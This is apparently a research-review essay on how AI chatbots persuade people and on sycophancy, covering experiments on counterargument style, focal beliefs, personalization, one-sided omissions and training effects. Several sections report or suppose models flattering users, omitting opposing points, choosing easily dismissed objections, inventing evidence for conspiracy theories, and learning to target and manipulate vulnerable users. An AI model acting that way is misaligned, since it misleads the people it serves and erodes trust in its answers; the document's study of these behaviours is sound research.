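In an experiment at the University of Copenhagen in the summer of 2023, Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues had GPT-4 write counterarguments to the political views of 3,303 people from the United States and Britain, according to The Decoder's *Respect instead of sarcasm*. To test the effects of style, they varied whether each argument was respectful or sarcastic, whether it relied on evidence or emotion, whether it showed willingness to compromise, and whether it came from a supporter of a party. Three people coded the quality of the participants' replies.

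A respectful tone made a high-quality reply 9 percentage points more likely. Evidence added 6 points and willingness to compromise 5. Party made little difference. Combining all the favourable features raised the chance of a constructive reply from 24% to 47%.

Participants also became more open to other perspectives, but their political views rarely changed. This is compatible with Velez and Liu's finding that a civil rebuttal weakens conviction, because Velez and Liu compared a rebuttal with an unrelated text, whereas the Copenhagen researchers mainly compared different styles of rebuttal. Courtesy or better evidence could improve the discussion without making a rebuttal more persuasive.

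Still, the difference between the two outcomes matters for judging assistants. A developer who read transcripts of users giving reasons, acknowledging the other side and staying polite might take this as a sign that the objections were working. The Copenhagen results suggest that users can do all of this without changing their opinions.

### Rebutting the reason behind an attitude

GPT-3 had information about what Velez and Liu's participants believed, but not why they believed it. A later preprint, *When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025), reports experiments that also took account of participants' reasons. Research on fact-checking has found that corrections reliably change people's beliefs about the facts but have negligible effects on their attitudes to the issue. The preprint proposes that this happens because many corrections address beliefs that the attitude doesn't depend on.

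A *focal belief* is one that a person names as central to their attitude on an issue. A *distal belief* is relevant to the issue, but the person doesn't name it as a reason. For example, someone might say they favour free public universities mainly because fees keep poor students out, which is a focal belief. If they also believe that free tuition would make the workforce more productive but don't mention this when explaining their attitude, it is a distal belief.

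Participants in two large online samples first described a strongly held attitude and the focal belief behind it in a conversation with a language model. The researchers then randomly assigned them to read a factual counterargument to their focal belief, a counterargument to a distal belief, or a placebo.

Both kinds of counterargument made people less confident in the belief each addressed. These effects were still present after a week in the preprint, and after ten days in the version forthcoming in the *American Political Science Review*, as Liu summarizes it on his website. But counterarguments to the focal belief changed people's attitudes more and for longer.

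A simple model with invented weights shows how two equally successful arguments can have such different effects. Suppose that support for free tuition, on a scale from 0 to 100, falls by half a point for every point of confidence the person loses in the claim about poor students, but by only a tenth of a point for every point lost in the claim about productivity. If each counterargument lowers confidence in its target by 20 points, the one about poor students reduces support by 10 points and the one about productivity by 2. Anyone who checked only whether the person accepted each counterargument would score the two equally.

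The difference may also arise because people respond more to an argument that feels like a reply to them. The focal argument answered something the participant had just said, while the distal argument raised a belief they hadn't mentioned. Simple inattention can't be the reason, since the distal argument lowered participants' confidence in the belief it addressed. But the design doesn't fully separate how central a belief is to the attitude from whether it had come up in the conversation.

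### Why this is the closest test so far

Most experiments on opposing arguments can't show persistence, because they don't show whether a different objection would have changed the same people's attitudes. The focal and distal experiment comes closer, because it assigned arguments at random. People in the distal group would presumably have changed their attitudes more, on average, if they had read an argument against their focal belief, so their attitudes survived partly because of which argument they happened to read.

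The experiment shows only that distal arguments have less effect on attitudes, not that they have none. It also differs from the population ethics example, where the user hears the Repugnant Conclusion and sets it aside. A participant in the distal group accepts the argument and loses some confidence in a belief, but keeps most of the attitude because it rested on something else.

The second pattern may be harder for the user to notice. Suppose our supporter of the total view holds it mainly because they think one person's gain can always make up for another's loss. They also believe, without giving it much weight, that economists can measure well-being quite precisely. An assistant could present good evidence that the measurements are crude. The user would concede the point and might well feel open-minded for having changed their mind, but the assistant would not have raised the torment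 objection, which challenges their main reason for holding the view.

The researchers randomly assigned which belief the language model attacked, so the comparison is informative about effects on people. It provides no evidence about which belief an assistant would target on its own. An assistant trained on user approval might drift towards distal beliefs, because people are more comfortable conceding a minor point than doubting a major one, but that is a guess.

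### Finding the focal belief requires knowing the user

The same result is also one of the better arguments for tailored selection. The researchers could target the focal belief only because they had asked each person what it was. An assistant that knows nothing about the user can guess the most common reason for supporting free tuition, but it will often be wrong. One supporter may care about poor students, another about the burden of debt, and a third may think that education is a right. An objection to the first supporter's main reason may matter little to the other two.

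However, knowing about a user doesn't automatically help. Argyle et al. (2025) found that customized messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The information seems to help when it reveals what the person's attitude depends on. A working paper by Liu and Velez also suggests this. Audio campaign advertisements built around the issue a respondent said was important to them raised support for a candidate in a hypothetical election by more than 10 percentage points, compared with a generic advertisement that had tested well. Tailoring to demographics or personality had mixed effects. The advertisements promoted a candidate rather than objecting to anyone's view, so these results are only indirect evidence about counterarguments.

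An assistant can learn a user's focal belief by asking for their main reason, without storing months of conversations. The assistant can then identify the objection most likely to change the user's mind. If it aims to keep the user comfortable, it would leave that objection out.

People's stated reasons may not be their real ones, but attitudes changed more when focal beliefs were undermined than when other relevant beliefs were, which suggests that people have at least some insight into what their political views rest on. Columbia University's *Beyond Belief Change* (2026), the announcement of a talk by Velez on the same research, describes focal beliefs as the ones people "use to justify" their attitudes, and a person can come up with a justification afterwards. If focal beliefs were only justifications of that kind, undermining them should have had no more effect than undermining any other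 relevant belief.

It is less clear that this carries over to philosophy, because the focal and distal counterarguments were factual and the issues were political. A supporter of free tuition can learn that fees deter fewer poor students than they had thought, but our user can't learn from a statistic whether one person's happiness can make up for another's torment. To challenge the user's belief about this, an assistant would have to describe a case and let the user judge it. The experiments don't show whether people who reconsider a moral intuition in this way change their wider view as readily as people who learn they had a fact wrong.

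## What personal information adds to a chatbot's persuasiveness

The experiments on focal beliefs suggest that knowing what a person's attitude rests on helps to persuade them. Other researchers have measured more broadly how much information about a user adds to a chatbot's persuasiveness, by supplying that information in some conversations and withholding it in others. Their results matter for tailored selection because an assistant can fit objections to a user only if people differ in what persuades them and the assistant can tell how they differ.

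### Debates against GPT-4

The best-known result comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people in the United States debated either another participant or GPT-4 on propositions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. In half the conditions, the opponent saw the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these facts to argue more persuasively.

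Each debate lasted about ten minutes, with an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion. Before and after the debate, participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5. The researchers assigned the sides at random, so many people argued for a position they didn't hold.

When GPT-4 had the personal information, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than with human opponents who had no personal information. Both the debater and the information differed in this comparison. The increase in odds means that when GPT-4 and the human opponents were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time.

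Measuring the effect of personal information requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. Relative to the human baseline, GPT-4 raised the odds by 81.2% with the information and by 21.9% without it, and the 21.9% increase was not statistically significant. The information therefore raised GPT-4's odds by about 49% (1.812 / 1.219 = 1.49). The published paper called this difference significant (P = 0.04), but in September 2026 Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues published an *Author Correction* explaining that they had made a calculation error. The correct P value is 0.07, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase. They now say this comparison can't establish that personalization gave GPT-4 an advantage.

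Later papers sometimes conflate the two comparisons. The preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), also made its comparison with human debaters, but *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) cites it among studies in which people rated personalized content as more persuasive than generic content. The preprint gave the increase as 81.7%, based on 820 participants, so both numbers get cited.

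Salvi and colleagues also compared the wording of GPT-4's arguments with and without the personal information and found no meaningful difference. They suspect that the information changed which issues GPT-4 raised, which would mean that it selected issues to persuade a particular person. They didn't test this idea, and after the correction it is less clear that the information made GPT-4 more persuasive.

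In every condition except personalized GPT-4, participants tended to move towards the side they had been told to argue. This is weak evidence about entrenchment, because the assigned side often wasn't their own, and people who spend ten minutes arguing for a position may persuade themselves.

### A small gain in a much larger study

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured the persuasive effect of personal information far more precisely in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Their three experiments involved 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale and explained their view in writing. A model then tried to persuade them in a conversation of two to ten turns.

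The researchers personalized these conversations in three ways:

- They added the participant's rating and written explanation to the model's instructions.
- They trained models on earlier persuasive conversations, about half of which came with the participant's rating, explanation and nine further details, including age, party and how important the issue was to them.
- They trained a *reward model*, a second model that predicted how far each possible reply would move the participant. It chose the best of 12 or 20 candidate replies, with or without the personal information.

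On average, personalization moved people an extra 0.43 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. The gain was similar for all three methods and never exceeded 1 point. Since the average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, personalization made the models roughly 5% more persuasive.

Other changes increased persuasiveness much more. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence added 2.29 points over telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Choosing replies with a reward model added 2.32 points for open-source models, but only 0.63 for commercial ones. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their *post-training*, the training a developer does after a model has learned from a large body of text, were 3.5 points apart.

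The 0.43-point estimate probably understates how much knowing the user adds to persuasiveness. The conversations averaged seven turns, so a model that started with no information could learn a participant's reasons from their replies. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore measured only the benefit of having the information at the start.

Hackenburg and colleagues instructed some models to draw out the participant's views before arguing, and others to appeal to the participant's moral values. Both groups were less persuasive than models given the basic instruction. Models were generally more persuasive when they made more factual claims, and time spent on the participant's outlook may have left less room for those.

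### Why the two results may differ

The two studies may not conflict. The corrected interval from Salvi and colleagues is wide enough to include effects close to zero, as well as a small benefit like the one Hackenburg and colleagues found.

If the difference is real, the amount of personal information is unlikely to explain it. The debates produced the larger estimate even though GPT-4 was given only six demographic facts in them, while Hackenburg's models received information about what participants thought and why.

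The space available for arguments is a more promising explanation. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage, so it could make only a few points. In the other study, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use evidence. Knowing which argument suits the listener helps less when a model can raise nearly all of them. If this is right, tailored selection matters most in short answers, such as one that defends a view and mentions a single objection.

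### Customizing the wording or the argument

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) compared customized and generic messages in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. They ran two experiments in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on school education with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's position using a generic message, a message customized with their survey answers, or one of two kinds of conversation. All four approaches moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and the customized message was not clearly better than the generic one. The experiments could reliably detect differences of 2 points or more, so they would probably have missed a gain of 0.43.

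Argyle and colleagues also had GPT-4o summarize the main argument of each message in one sentence. The summaries were largely the same across conditions, as the researchers wanted, so that they could study customization without also varying the quality of the argument. They therefore mostly tested whether it helps to present the same argument differently to different people, not whether it helps to change the argument itself, as an assistant does when it replaces the torment objection with the Repugnant Conclusion.

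In an earlier experiment, reported in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts instructed the model to use a person's attributes to choose its arguments as well as its tone and style. Argyle and colleagues report that this also produced little gain in persuasiveness.

Personalization can even make a chatbot less persuasive. In *Tailored Truths* (2025), a personalized debater did worse than a simple one, although a system that combined personalization with statistics outperformed both. This seems odd, because a persuader who has information about someone could always ignore it and use the generic argument. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) makes a similar point and concludes that researchers should ask which kinds of personalization work, and by how much. The poor results may therefore reflect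 how the models used the information.

In a 2026 experiment, Caffier and colleagues showed about 1,300 people social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities. Some posts were generic, some targeted the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some targeted a very different person. For example, an older, religious conservative might see an appeal meant for a young, secular liberal. Participants could give away a ten-cent bonus.

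Personalized posts raised no more money than generic ones in the first study. In the second, they attracted 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts. In both studies, readers rated GPT-4.5's posts no more persuasive when they were matched to them than when they were generic, but clearly less persuasive when they were mismatched. The average ratings in the second study were 4.93 out of 7 for matched posts, 4.94 for generic posts and 4.55 for mismatched posts.

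In these ratings, at least, information about readers helped more with avoiding a bad message than with improving a decent one. The donations don't show the same asymmetry, since mismatched posts raised about as much as generic ones in the second study. The tone of a mismatched appeal can also put readers off, which isn't a problem for a well-written objection that they can answer.

Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, gave a chatbot information that users hadn't chosen to share. Twenty-four people wore a virtual reality headset and talked to GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against their opinions. In some conversations, the headset passed their heart rate and pupil size to the model. Participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of these conversations, compared with 26% of the others. The sample is very small, and along with the sensor data the model received instructions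 to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, so the data may not explain the whole difference.

### Answering a believer's own evidence

The best case for fitting counterarguments to the person comes from research on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers discuss a conspiracy theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to rebut the evidence they gave for it. The model received each person's belief rating and instructions to persuade them "based on their own reasoning" (the instructions are reproduced in Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026, *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*).

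Conversations with the chatbot reduced belief in the conspiracy theory by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. They also reduced belief among people with deeply entrenched views and weakened belief in unrelated conspiracy theories. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot's claims as true, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

These results show that detailed answers to a person's own evidence can change their mind. The comparison group talked to the AI about an unrelated topic, so it's unclear how much of the change came from the tailoring. An equally detailed generic rebuttal might have done nearly as well, though it would have missed some believers' reasons.

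Wardle and colleagues found transcripts in which unconvinced participants dismissed the chatbot as naive or too trusting of official sources. They suggest that the conversation may have reinforced these participants' beliefs, but the transcripts can't establish this.

The 2024 experiments used a model that is now several generations old. A follow-up, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), found that similar conversations can also raise belief in conspiracy theories. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued for or against it. With standard GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points out of 100 when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it.

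Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points under instructions that allowed them to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 had the same instructions but usually refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points.

When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, its arguments for conspiracy theories raised belief by just 4.6 points, while its arguments against them worked about as well as before. The remaining increase is relevant to tailored selection because mostly true statements still moved people towards a conclusion that was usually false. The model could do this by emphasizing suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

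However, these participants started out undecided and talked to a model that openly took a side. The researchers name the entrenchment of existing believers as a subject for future work.

### Moving people and leaving them in place

All these experiments test whether personal information helps a chatbot change people's minds. The risk in tailored selection is that the same information helps an assistant choose counterarguments that leave their minds unchanged. A small effect on persuasion is reassuring about this risk only if the effect is small for certain reasons.

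One explanation is that people respond to arguments in much the same way. Salvi and colleagues point out that targeted messages can work only if people respond differently to the same message, and that researchers dispute how much they do. If everyone responded alike, no objection would be especially easy for a particular user to dismiss, so tailoring the selection to that user would have no added effect.

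Another possibility is that people differ, but a good generic argument already works on most of them. Personal information would then help a persuader only a little, but it could be very useful for choosing arguments that don't persuade. Suppose a view faces ten respected objections. Each user has a ready answer to exactly one of them, and a tenth of users can answer each objection. An objection lowers a user's confidence by 10 points if they can't answer it and by nothing if they can.

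| How the assistant chooses one objection | Average fall in confidence |
| --- | --- |
| Without knowing anything about the user | 9 points |
| Knows the user and picks one they can't answer | 10 points |
| Knows the user and picks the one they can answer | 0 points |

In this case, an experiment on persuasion would show that personal information adds only one point. An assistant that wanted to leave users' views unchanged could use the same information to remove all 9 points.

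The asymmetry depends on how many objections each user can answer. If each user could answer nine of the ten, a randomly chosen objection would lower confidence by only 1 point on average, and personal information would add 9 points to persuasion. But then experiments should find large gains from personalization, and most have not. Their results could mean either that most good objections work on most people or that people hardly differ in which objections work on them. The experiments on focal beliefs are evidence against the second explanation, because the effect of a counterargument depended on what the person's attitude was based on.

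In this example, the assistant also needs better information to leave people unmoved than a persuader needs to move them. A persuader who picks at random avoids the one answered objection nine times out of ten, while the assistant has to identify it. The user's age and party would rarely be enough to do that, but a remembered conversation in which the user said they accept the Repugnant Conclusion would be. Even if the assistant found the answered objection for only half of its users, the average fall in confidence would shrink from 9 points to 5.

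Leaving people's views unchanged is also easier because those views usually don't change much anyway. Even in the headset experiment, where the chatbot was trying to persuade people, they kept the same rating in 44 of 93 conversations. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* finds that a chatbot is also less convincing when people think it is politically biased. An assistant could leave most users' views unchanged without knowing anything about them by giving weak objections, though these are easier to spot than objections a particular user would dismiss.

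The reward model in Hackenburg's study picked the replies it predicted would persuade participants most. A developer could use the same method to pick replies that users will like, which may favour objections those users can answer. In at least one experiment, a personalized chatbot drifted towards its users' views.

The evidence on persuasion therefore makes tailored selection less worrying, but doesn't eliminate the concern. It is most reassuring about assistants that know only a few demographic facts and give long answers. In the ten-objection example, an assistant that showed three objections could include only one that the user had already answered, and the other two would still have their effect.

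## Models that leave out opposing points once they know the user

In most of the persuasion experiments, researchers told a chatbot which side to argue. People rarely do this when they ask an assistant an ordinary question, so the considerations it includes depend on its training. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) provide the closest test of this in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They checked whether models' replies left out one side's case, and whether information about the user made this more common.

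### Adding an identity, an opinion or both

Fu and colleagues started with 450 political dilemmas about the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy. For each, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote a short news item with evidence for both a left-leaning and a right-leaning position. In one item, a city raises its minimum wage. Low-wage workers' hourly earnings then rise by 20%, but 12% of small businesses report moving to neighbouring areas within a year.

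Thirteen models then gave an opinion on the items in no more than 200 words, under four conditions:

- In the baseline condition, the model saw only the news item.
- In the identity condition, it also saw a description of the user as a member of one of nine groups from the Pew Research Center's 2021 typology of the American public. "Faith and Flag Conservatives", for example, are mostly older, white and highly religious Republicans.
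- In the opinion condition, it saw a first-person passage that argued for one side of the item without revealing anything about the writer.
- In the last condition, it saw both an identity and an opinion.

A panel of three models scored each reply's stance from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right), and Fu and colleagues subtracted the baseline score to find how far the added information had shifted the reply. The panel also flagged four kinds of bias by majority vote. The most relevant here is *selection bias*, in which a reply presents one side's facts or arguments and omits the other's, for example by discussing the workers' higher earnings but not the departing businesses.

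### How often the models left out one side

The table shows the share of replies that the judges flagged for selection bias. Each model's figure is the average of its rates in the five policy areas.

| Information about the user | All 13 models | Gemma 4 31B (Google) | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | Mistral Small 3.2 (Mistral AI) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9% | 15% | 20% | 3% |
| Identity | 20% | 52% | 45% | 7% |
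| Opinion | 28% | 23% | 23% | 42% |
| Identity and opinion | 39% | 54% | 55% | 27% |

On average, omissions doubled when the model was given the user's identity and tripled when it was given the user's opinion, but models differed greatly. Gemma and Kimi left out one side mainly when given an identity, and Mistral mainly when given an opinion. The gap was even wider for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which left out one side in 55% of its replies when given a stated opinion but 9% when given an identity.

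The stance scores show the same split. Right-leaning and left-leaning identities moved Kimi's replies 15.8 points apart, compared with 4.6 points for Llama. Stated opinions moved Llama's replies 10.3 points apart. Across the 13 models, those that shifted most in response to identity tended to shift least in response to opinion (rank correlation −0.76). Thirteen models are too few to settle the exact ranking, but a test that used only stated opinions would have missed much of the shift in Kimi's replies.

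Kimi also moved against stated opinions, leaning left when the user argued for the right and right when the user argued for the left. This reveals a limitation of the measure, which flags that one side is missing but not which side. Most models' replies leaned towards the user's opinion, so the missing side was probably the opposing one in most cases, but Kimi may often have left out the user's own side when replying to a stated opinion.

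An omission can be hard to notice. In one published example, a news item reported that stricter air quality rules had raised investment in renewable energy by 22% and manufacturers' compliance costs by 12%. The user, a Faith and Flag Conservative, complained about the costs. Llama discussed the burden on small businesses and families, recommended "a more balanced approach" and suggested helping firms with their expenses. Its reply sounded moderate but never mentioned the increase in investment, and the judges gave it an average score of +8.5. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) uses the term "perspective sycophancy" for replies that mirror a user's outlook too closely, which they can do without openly agreeing with the user.

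Models can also infer a user's views incorrectly. When a user from the "Committed Conservatives" group argued for a left-leaning position, responses from Kimi and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B still moved almost 7 points to the right. That user would have seen objections to their own view, but only because the responses reflected the group stereotype rather than what the user had said.

### How much weight the omission rates can bear

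Fu and colleagues asked the models for an opinion on a news item, not for the strongest objections to the user's view. Someone giving an opinion may reasonably concentrate on one side. This can't explain why omissions rose above baseline, but the rates could be quite different if the user asked what was wrong with their position.

The increase in the opinion condition may also be partly due to the questions that ended many of the opinion passages, such as whether public safety should come first. A reply that answers such a question will naturally focus on the evidence the user raised. The identity condition doesn't have this problem, so its smaller increase may be better evidence that models fit their answers to the user. But the instructions told the model that its analysis was for this particular user, and the descriptions included political attitudes as well as demographic facts.

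The judges are another weakness. Two of the three, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma, were also among the models tested. Fu and colleagues had people rate the stance of 100 replies, and these ratings correlated moderately with the judges' scores (0.63), but they report no such check of the omission flags. The increase between conditions is more believable than the exact percentages, since a judge that flags too many replies would probably do so in every condition. But a judge that counted any strong lean as an omission would exaggerate the increase too.

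The 13 models included none of the current flagships from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and they ran with as little reasoning as their settings allowed. Newer models might omit fewer opposing points. But each test was a single exchange, and models may accommodate users more as a conversation goes on.

### Omitting an objection and choosing an easy one

The experiment shows that some models include different points when they have information about the user, but not that they choose objections the user can dismiss. The published news items typically contained one main fact for each side, so a model could mention the opposing fact or drop it but had little opportunity to choose between several opposing facts.

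Suppose a user supports a higher minimum wage and has long believed that firms unable to pay it should close and be replaced by others. A reply that mentioned business closures would avoid the flag without giving this user anything new to think about. This user might be troubled to learn that employers had cut workers' hours, but a reply could omit this and still avoid the flag.

The omissions Fu and colleagues measured may also do less harm than omissions elsewhere. A user who shares a news item has presumably read it, so they have already seen the evidence the reply leaves out. By contrast, someone who asks an open question about population ethics may never learn of the torment objection.

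### Views that users reveal without stating them

Fu and colleagues stated the user's identity in the instructions, but in ordinary use an assistant may have to infer it. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested this situation with ChatGPT, which was then running GPT-4o. They gave it statements about abortion, gun rights, vaccination and diversity programmes that matched common Republican or Democratic views, without naming a party. They entered these either as custom instructions, which ChatGPT applies to every conversation, or through discussions that ChatGPT saved to its memory. They then asked eight questions about other subjects in new sessions.

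The answers matched the politics the statements implied, and memory had much the same effect as custom instructions. The words "economy" and "local" appeared more often in the Republican-leaning user's answers, and "democracy" and "global" in the Democratic-leaning user's. Even when two answers covered the same topic, they gave different reasons. The study was small and mainly qualitative, and some of the differences may reflect the ordinary randomness of ChatGPT's answers. Still, it suggests that a remark about guns can affect which considerations a user later sees on an unrelated question.

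At first, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu repeated their statements up to ten times without giving reasons, and ChatGPT saved nothing. After they discussed the reasons for a view on abortion, it saved the view and some of those reasons, including that women should decide for themselves whether to become mothers. Notes like this give an assistant some of the information it would need to predict which objections a user can already answer. They could also help it find an objection to the user's focal belief.

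A user's wording can reveal their views even when the assistant has no stored information about the user. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, gave ten models pairs of questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed models. Turning off an assistant's memory therefore doesn't guarantee that it will select counterarguments without being influenced by the user's views.

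Macmillan-Scott and colleagues measured the stance of the answers, not which arguments they contained. A finding by Mundada and colleagues bears more directly on omission. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) reports their finding that revealing a user's belief can be enough to reduce the diversity of perspectives in a model's open-ended answers. The same paper summarizes *AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026), in which language models posed as users with different politics in conversations with ChatGPT and Grok. In most of the conversations, the chatbots adjusted their agreement and confidence to match the user's apparent ideology.

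### A chatbot that gave ground in debate

Longer conversations give a model more chances to adapt to the user. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) reports a median sycophancy rate among 13 assistants of 50% when simulated users asked direct questions and 79% when they argued their case.

In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) recruited 266 participants and assigned each a topic from a list of 50, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. One group read a fixed statement opposing their view and could search the web. Two other groups debated GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to argue against them, for at least ten minutes. For one of these groups, GPT-4o also had personal information about each participant, including their demographics, self-description, initial opinion and written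 reasons.

Participants rated their agreement with the topic before and after each debate. The researchers also had GPT-4o give a rating after each debate, based on the conversation. The table shows the average size of the change on a five-point scale, regardless of direction.

| Group | Change in participants | Change in GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed statement | 0.75 | None |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
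| Personalized chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

Neither chatbot changed people's opinions significantly more than the fixed statement did. GPT-4o's position shifted more than the participants' opinions did, despite its instructions, and usually ended up closer to neutral without switching sides. The measure of participants' opinion change can't show entrenchment because it counts becoming more convinced the same as becoming less convinced.

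GPT-4o moved further when it had personal information, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that personalization amplified the shifts on both sides. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the published averages and standard deviations imply that the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o is about 1.7 times its standard error, which chance could produce. Personalization may also have helped the chatbot persuade some people. Six participants in the personalized group swapped positions with GPT-4o, compared with one in the standard group.

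Some of GPT-4o's concessions may have been justified responses to good arguments. It changed its stance after 41% of messages that used logical argument, but personal stories and emotional appeals were almost as effective, at 40% each. When one participant described discovering a love of volunteering through a school requirement, GPT-4o replied that the story showed how a requirement could "spark a passion for volunteering". The anecdote is relevant, but it doesn't answer every objection to compulsory service.

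Jiang and colleagues didn't count the objections GPT-4o raised or withdrew, but a chatbot that starts by opposing the user and ends up near neutral has probably dropped some of its objections. Participants noticed that the gap between the chatbot's position and their own had narrowed but underestimated by how much, and they rated the personalized chatbot no more sycophantic than the standard one. A user who doesn't notice the chatbot's shift may think they have won the argument. If Tormala and Petty are right about resistance, winning easily against an opponent who seems capable could entrench the user's view.

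### How training could produce the habit

Developers commonly train assistants on people's choices between pairs of answers. They first train a *preference model* to predict which answer people will choose, then adjust the assistant to give answers that this model scores highly.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's human preference data on 23 features, then tested which features predicted people's choices. Whether an answer matched the user's views was one of the best predictors. They also found that five assistants of the time judged the same argument more favourably when the user said they liked it, and more harshly when the user said they disliked it.

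Sharma and colleagues found that stronger optimization against the preference model used to train Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others. Human raters also favor other qualities, including truthfulness, which can discourage sycophancy. The findings make it plausible that training on ratings teaches assistants to leave out unwelcome points, but they didn't measure such omissions directly.

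Tailored selection also requires a model to treat users differently, which models can learn to do in training. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate users who would reward it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. This manipulation was much cruder than leaving out an objection, but the result shows why an assistant that gives most users a fair set of objections could still fail a particular group.

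The theoretical paper *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* models an AI whose objective includes the user's perceived welfare as well as accuracy. The AI's advice is biased towards what the user would like to believe. Users who expect this can correct for the predictable part of the bias, but they still learn less because the advice depends less on the facts. Users who underestimate the bias mistake the AI's accommodation of their wishes for information about the facts.

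Newer results suggest that user approval is only part of the explanation. Elbouanani and colleagues ran nearly 150,000 simulated debates with four models from the Qwen and Llama families. The models accepted arguments from left-leaning users more often than from right-leaning users, even when both defended the same position. The researchers then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-8B, on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's xAI. The copy trained on Wikipedia was 13.1 percentage points more likely to accept a left-leaning user's argument than a right-leaning user's, while the copy trained on Grokipedia was 1.2 points less likely. A model's training data therefore partly determines whose arguments it accepts, and an assistant may challenge one side's supporters more than the other's.

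At least one current flagship model has a Pander Score close to zero, so developers can evidently avoid much of the visible problem. But training that makes answers look more balanced wouldn't necessarily solve the rest. If raters favour answers whose objections they can easily dismiss, such training would reduce the omissions that Fu and colleagues measured, but it would also encourage models to choose easily dismissed objections, which the study's judges couldn't detect.

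## One-sided AI advice that moved people away from their first leaning

A model that leaves out opposing points does harm only if the omissions affect what people think or do. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this with an ordinary chatbot that favoured whichever option the user already leaned towards. People who had leaned in opposite directions made more similar choices after talking to it than without a chat. Most experts had expected the chatbot to push people further in the direction they already leaned.

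### Ten decisions and a stated leaning

In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 adults in the United States. Each completed ten tasks drawn at random from 30 that other economists had already compiled, so the researchers couldn't pick tasks that suited a particular result. Some tasks had a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill. Others depended on preferences or values, such as dividing $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, or deciding how much of a contest winner's prize to give to the loser. Most of the tasks involved real money.

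After reading about a task and answering two comprehension questions, participants said which way they were leaning. In one task, they could share $3 with a stranger and said whether they leaned towards sending "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". The researchers then randomly gave them no chat, a chat with an ordinary chatbot, or a chat with a more sycophantic one. Everyone experienced all three conditions across their ten tasks.

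Both chatbots ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 and had instructions to be friendly and to keep replies to about two sentences. The more sycophantic one had an extra instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. Participants opened the chat with an editable, ready-made message that described the decision and stated their leaning. They talked for two and a half to four minutes, then made their final choice.

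### How the chatbot favoured the user's side

Conlon and Schwardmann drew up a list of 201 considerations, between six and seven per task on average, each favouring one of the two directions. In one task, for example, participants decided how many counting jobs to do for pay. The good hourly rate was a reason to do more, and the tedium was a reason to do fewer. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, read all the conversations and recorded which considerations the chatbot had raised. Research assistants who checked a sample of 160 conversations agreed with Claude on 79% of the items and with one another on 73%.

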